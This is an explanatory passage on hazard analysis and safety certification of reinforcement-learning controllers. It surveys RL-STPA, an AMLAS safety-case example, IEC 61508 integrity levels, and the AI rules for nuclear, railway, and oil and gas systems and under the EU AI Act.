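Many methods of hazard analysis start from components and ask what happens when one fails. A policy can cause an accident while every component works. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control actions instead. For the action "close the pipeline valve", analysts would ask when it is dangerous to

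- leave the valve open, for example because gas is feeding a leak
- close it, for example because there is no leak and pressure will build up behind it
- close it too early or too late
- stop closing it too soon, or keep it closed too long

Analysts then work out what could cause each dangerous action and write requirements to prevent it. When the controller is a neural network, they can still list the dangerous actions, but they cannot trace the causes through the control logic.

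In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace that part of the analysis with experiments. They divide the learned task into phases, test the policy in each phase under disturbances, and look for conditions associated with dangerous actions. They then change the reward or the training to address those conditions and repeat the process.

Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. They trained it with proximal policy optimization for 20 million steps and divided the flight into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, with 20 runs per condition. The drone got past a single tree in every run without wind or in a light breeze of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90%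 of runs. Its usual mistake was steering too little or too much.

The results do not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure probability of up to about 22%. Even without wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, which the researchers had listed as a hazard. They planned further training at each wind level and a new penalty for flying too close, but they report no results from either, so the paper does not show that feeding hazards back into training works.

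The method aims for systematic coverage by testing a grid of disturbances, including sensor noise, delays, slow motors, wind and fog. Testing seven disturbances at five levels each would require 78,125 combinations, or about 1.6 million runs at 20 runs per combination. The case study varied only the wind and the trees, and does not report how much of the grid it covered. Even a complete grid would omit any disturbance that nobody had listed.

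Testing each phase separately can also miss hazards that arise in the transition between phases. The obstacle test starts the drone at a fixed distance from the tree, but in a full flight the first phase might bring it there too fast or at a bad angle. A reactor has similar transitions, for example from heating the coolant to raising power. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every hazard. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, a related framework also tried on drone landing, adds statistical bounds.

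### A safety case for a learned policy

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning. The adapted method has six stages: safety scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. The data stage yields a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a separate verification plan, rather than the datasets it yields in supervised learning. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy.

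The example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 ordinary trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' test | Ordinary verification | Starts near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
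| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both ordinary tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues would therefore send the design back to the data stage. This is good evidence for having a second team, responsible for verification, look for hard cases. Once the developers know about the hard case, though, they can train for it, and the second team needs new tests.

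The passes are weaker evidence than they appear. With 60.2% success in 1,000 trials, the true success rate could be a little under 58%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the tests compare that limit with an average. Many missions could exceed 20 steps even though the average is 15.5.

The verification team also built a simplified probability model from 5,000 further trials and checked the requirements on it. The model gave similar averages and did not reveal the weakness near the obstacle. The formulas in the paper swap the codes for success and collision, so the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest this is a misprint, but the same error in a real verification would produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

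The two methods complement each other because RL-STPA helps engineers discover the system's safety requirements, which Imrie and colleagues take as given.

### Safety integrity levels

Many safety cases need a numerical reliability target for a safety function. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the probability of failure on demand if the function rarely has to act, and on the number of dangerous failures per hour if it acts often or continuously.

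| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Supporting a SIL 1 claim by testing alone would take about 30 demands without a failure, and a SIL 4 claim would take about 30,000. The hourly limit for SIL 4 is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation.

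Engineers choose the level from the risk they have to reduce:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the pressure in a vessel gets too high once in five years and the owner can tolerate one rupture in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If a learned controller outside the shutdown system makes high pressure ten times as frequent, the limit becomes 1 in 20,000, which is SIL 4. If the owner keeps the old shutdown system, the expected rate of ruptures rises tenfold. A safety case therefore has to include the learned controller even if it performs no safety function.

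Engineers can estimate how often hardware fails from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. The standard calls this a systematic failure and deals with it mainly by prescribing how engineers develop and check the software, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A learned policy has trouble meeting these requirements.

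### Usual evidence and trained networks

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints in full, assesses which of the software techniques in IEC 61508 suit AI. Most of the techniques suit the ordinary code that runs a network, such as its mathematical libraries. Coding standards and similar measures are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

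The strictest form of structural test coverage requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "shut down if pressure is high or water level is low", three tests are enough: one with neither condition, one with only high pressure and one with only low level. A typical neural network has no such decisions in its code to test.

Engineers also cannot add protections to a learned policy one hazard at a time. In conventional software, they can write a check for low water level and test it separately. Extra training runs with low water may improve a policy's response to that hazard but worsen its response to a stuck valve.

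Reinforcement learning is also difficult to test. A test needs a correct answer to compare with, but engineers often use reinforcement learning because they do not know the best action in every situation. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests comparing such a system with a well-tested alternative, but if the policy and a PID controller disagree, the policy may be wrong or may have found a better action. Its other suggestion is to change the design so that safety no longer depends on the model.

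According to the technical report, the usual black-box tests, simulation and statistical tests can still be applied to AI. Formal proof is likely to work for parts of an AI system but unlikely to work for all of it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report also classifies AI by its role in the plant. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
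|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions in a safety system | A learned policy that decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without making its decisions | Software that looks for faults in shutdown equipment |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop a safety system | An agent that helps to prove an interlocking safe |
| C | Outside the safety system but able to affect it | A learned metro driver beneath train protection |
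| D | Outside and unable to affect it | An agent that studies copied data on an isolated computer |

A second scale describes the technology. Engineers can develop class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, but suitable ones exist. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning usually falls into class II or III. The report puts a camera network for a car in class II, because it finds a suitable method for each property the network needs.

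For levels A1 to C, the scheme assumes that learning stops before the system goes into service. Guo and colleagues' gas dispatching agent keeps learning in use, so it would not meet this assumption. If it controlled valves, it could affect how often the shutdown system has to act, which would place it at level C.

TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, engineers are to use TS 22440 together with existing safety standards. It was still in preparation in 2026, and the comment period for a draft of its third part, which covers examples, closed on 11 April that year, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

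A third edition of IEC 61508 is also close to completion. Voting on its general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The draft scope, which the British standards body BSI gives on a page of the same title, says the new edition would apply to class I on its own and to class II in combination with TS 22440. It would therefore cover some trained networks, but only together with TS 22440, which was still a draft in the spring.

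The draft also notes that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware for a network that has no SIL, so buyers need to ask whether the rating covers the network or only the hardware.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have their own standards for instrumentation and control. IEC 61226 sorts functions into categories by their importance to safety, and IEC 60880 covers software for the highest category, which includes reactor protection. In the United States, IEEE 603 sets criteria for safety systems.

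The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has no regulations specific to AI and considers its existing ones sufficient, according to Fierce Network's *Op-Ed*. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official described the regulations as flexible enough for AI, but thought it harder to establish whether a system is explainable enough to meet them. A review of the NRC's more detailed guides, described in NEI Magazine, found that those on safety software are adequate for AI but may need additions.

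The NRC is meanwhile making it easier to use conventional digital equipment. In November 2026 it asked for comments on draft guidance that removes wording that plant owners had read as barring digital changes to reactor protection systems, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The draft doesn't indicate that the NRC would accept a learned policy, because a digital protection system with fixed, reviewable logic is very different from one.

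American nuclear plants use AI mainly to assist staff. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one such product, launched in August. By October, nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI for their operations and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Learned control has been tried only in small tests, such as the one at Purdue's research reactor.

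In a 2024 paper, the British and Canadian regulators and the NRC recommend continuous monitoring, a modular approach, sound data and clear documentation, according to MeriTalk. They also observe that the speed of AI development clashes with the nuclear industry's slow, methodical way of making changes. British law leaves the choice of technology open but requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and to show this in a safety case. The three regulators knew of no way to quantify an AI component's failure probability, so a safety case for learned reactor protection would lack a central part of its argument.

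The IAEA publishes safety guides, including SSG-39 on instrumentation and control, but does not license reactors. According to the NRC, it also gives regulators a forum to compare their approaches to AI.

### Railways

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, lists AI and machine learning in its table of software design techniques. For software without a safety integrity level (SIL), the table neither recommends AI nor advises against it. A draft amendment from April 2026, partly reproduced in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, adds guidance on AI but no new requirements. Its publication is planned for April 2027.

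The draft lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving:

- The training data may leave out situations that occur in service.
- Nobody can tell how much of the trained software the tests cover.
- It is hard to check that the software has learned the right function.
- Small, deliberate changes to the input can mislead the software, which learns correlations rather than causes.

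If a learned function needs a safety integrity level (SIL), its developers have to write the training algorithm and the model's code to that level. They also need evidence for the training itself, but the draft does not specify what evidence would be enough.

The draft is more permissive about AI as a tool, stating that the table does not directly apply to programs that help engineers write or check software. Developers should record which model version they used and make sure they can reproduce its results, which is difficult with a cloud service that changes without notice. An agent that suggests invariants for an interlocking proof fits this role well because a conventional proof system checks every suggestion.

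Driverless trains do not require learned software. Trains without a driver at the front already run on main lines, according to Xie and Yang. On an open railway, though, such a train needs another way to watch the track, and recognising a person or a fallen tree is hard to program by hand. Seisenberger and colleagues note that the European standards generally do not allow certification of AI-based systems for this kind of train control. They cite a proposal by Peleska and colleagues to supplement the standards with UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that relies on safety cases.

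### Oil and gas

IEC 61511 is the main standard for automatic shutdown systems in oil and gas, and it applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industry. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) collects the whole series. Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, an owner's safety case can credit the ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. The same limit would apply to a learned controller in that role, however well it performed in tests.

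British law requires the operator of an offshore oil or gas installation to have an accepted safety case before production starts. In 2023 the Norwegian classification society DNV, which inspects ships and offshore structures against technical rules, issued a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes certain safety components as high-risk if they are used in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of such systems have to manage risks, document the design, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027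 at the latest.

It is less clear which learned policies count as safety components. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a policy that controls gas pressure. An explanatory passage describes the safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A learned leak alarm fits both descriptions, while an ordinary pressure controller fits only the first.

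Neither trains nor oil production is on the list. The Act leaves trains mainly to European rail law, which lawmakers are to bring into line with the Act's requirements later.

### Which uses are open

This table compares the sectors at the end of 2026. It is based on the standards and known installations because regulators do not issue a simple list of permitted uses.

| Use | Nuclear | Railways | Oil and gas |
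|---|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis | Open | Open, with extra checks for tools that help to develop safety software | Open |
| Advice to operators | Open, and staff assistants are common in the US | Open if no safety function depends on it | Open, and tried alongside gas dispatchers |
| Control beneath a protection system | Tried on a research reactor | Possible for functions without a SIL | In commercial use at a gas plant |
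| Protection itself | No accepted route | No accepted route | No accepted route |

"Open" still comes with conditions. If operators act on the advice, the safety case has to consider both wrong advice and the loss of situation awareness seen in the formaldehyde trial.

### Strict rules and tired operators

The argument for strict rules is that nobody can yet measure how reliably a learned policy handles emergencies. Emergencies are too rare to supply enough test results, and a simulator may have the same errors as the policy. If 50 plants install the same policy, a flaw can also affect all of them in the same week, whereas 50 crews are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Permission to use a policy is also hard to withdraw once a plant has reduced its staff in reliance on it.

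Critics can reply that the rules compare a learned system with an ideal instead of with current practice. Suppose a tired operator mishandles 1 emergency in 20 and a learned policy would mishandle 1 in 100. Refusing the policy for lack of a certificate would leave the plant with five times as many mishandled emergencies. Railways have long made this kind of comparison, under the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

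Strict rules can also be circular, because a regulator wants operating experience that the owner cannot collect without permission. Running the policy in shadow mode helps, but it shows only what the policy would have done in situations that the operators created, not whether it would have recovered from its own mistakes.

The critics' argument is weak for protection systems, because a learned shutdown system would usually replace conventional automatic equipment, which does not get tired, so the strict rules there probably do little to reduce safety. It is also weak for most advice and routine control, which the rules already allow. It is strongest where a person now does the safety-critical work and no conventional machine can take over, such as watching the track from a train or handling a gas kick. Evidence for learned systems in these tasks is still limited, but a fair assessment would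 measure how often people fail at them. The 1 in 20 figure above is invented, and without a measured figure neither side can show that it is right.
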